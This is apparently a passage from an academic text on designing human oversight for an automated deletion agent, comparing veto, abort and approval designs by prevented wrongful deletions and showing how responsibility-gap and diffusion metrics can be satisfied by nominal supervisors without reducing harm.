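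To choose a design, a designer needs the whole distribution of the times operators take to notice requests, not just the average. In the original model, the average is 5.5 steps. An operator who notices half of all requests at step 1 and the other half at step 10 has the same average. If this operator judges correctly, the veto, the abort and the combined design each prevent 50 wrongful deletions out of 100, so the combined design loses its advantage. The designer also needs to measure the distribution under each design, because a design that asks too often may make operators less attentive.

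The designer also has to model what the system does when the operator doesn't answer, regardless of how the button is labelled. If the system treats an unanswered approval request as a "yes" after three steps, the operator has only a veto right, and prevention falls from 100 to 30.

The choice of harms also involves judgements that no model checker can test. In the drone study, the engineer scores each consequence, and the model checker can confirm that the drone follows these scores but not that they are right. For a drone that loses contact with its base, the scores make crashing with damage only to itself preferable to waiting too long for the connection to return.

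### Designing for blame

A designer who tries to minimise gaps and diffusion may make blame easy to assign without making harm rarer. If the deletion agent is a fixed program and a single operator must approve each deletion, exactly one person is responsible for every wrongful deletion that goes through, so there are no gaps and no diffusion. This remains true even if the operator refuses only 13.6% of wrongful deletions and approves the rest.

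A purely formal change can produce an even better score. Suppose the designer lets the program act alone but appoints a supervisor who switches it on each morning and never sees its requests. Like a user who chooses automatic approval, the supervisor is then counterfactually responsible for every wrongful deletion. Gaps fall from 100 to 0, there is no diffusion, and no urgent deletion is late as long as the supervisor switches the program on. All 100 wrongful deletions still happen. The formula for the supervisor's ability to prevent them is also true, so a designer who checks only abilities would miss the problem too.

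The company has set this supervisor up in advance as a moral crumple zone. Under inexcusable responsibility, the supervisor has an excuse if delays also count as harm, because leaving the program off would have blocked urgent deletions too. Parker and colleagues' completeness requirement has a similar effect, because critics who name an alternative the supervisor should have chosen must also say which other values it would have satisfied or violated.

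A designer can just as easily reduce diffusion without changing who clicks which button. Modeling the two approvers as one agent, as one can model the two chambers of Congress, lowers diffusion from 100 to 0 in the fixed-program model. The designer therefore has to decide who counts as an agent before comparing designs.

It is safer to compare designs by how often they are likely to cause each harm, and to use gaps and diffusion only to choose between designs with similar results. The designer can estimate those rates before deployment by mixing harmless test deletions into a trial and recording when the operators notice them and which ones they stop. The supervisor who only switches the program on would stop none of the test deletions.
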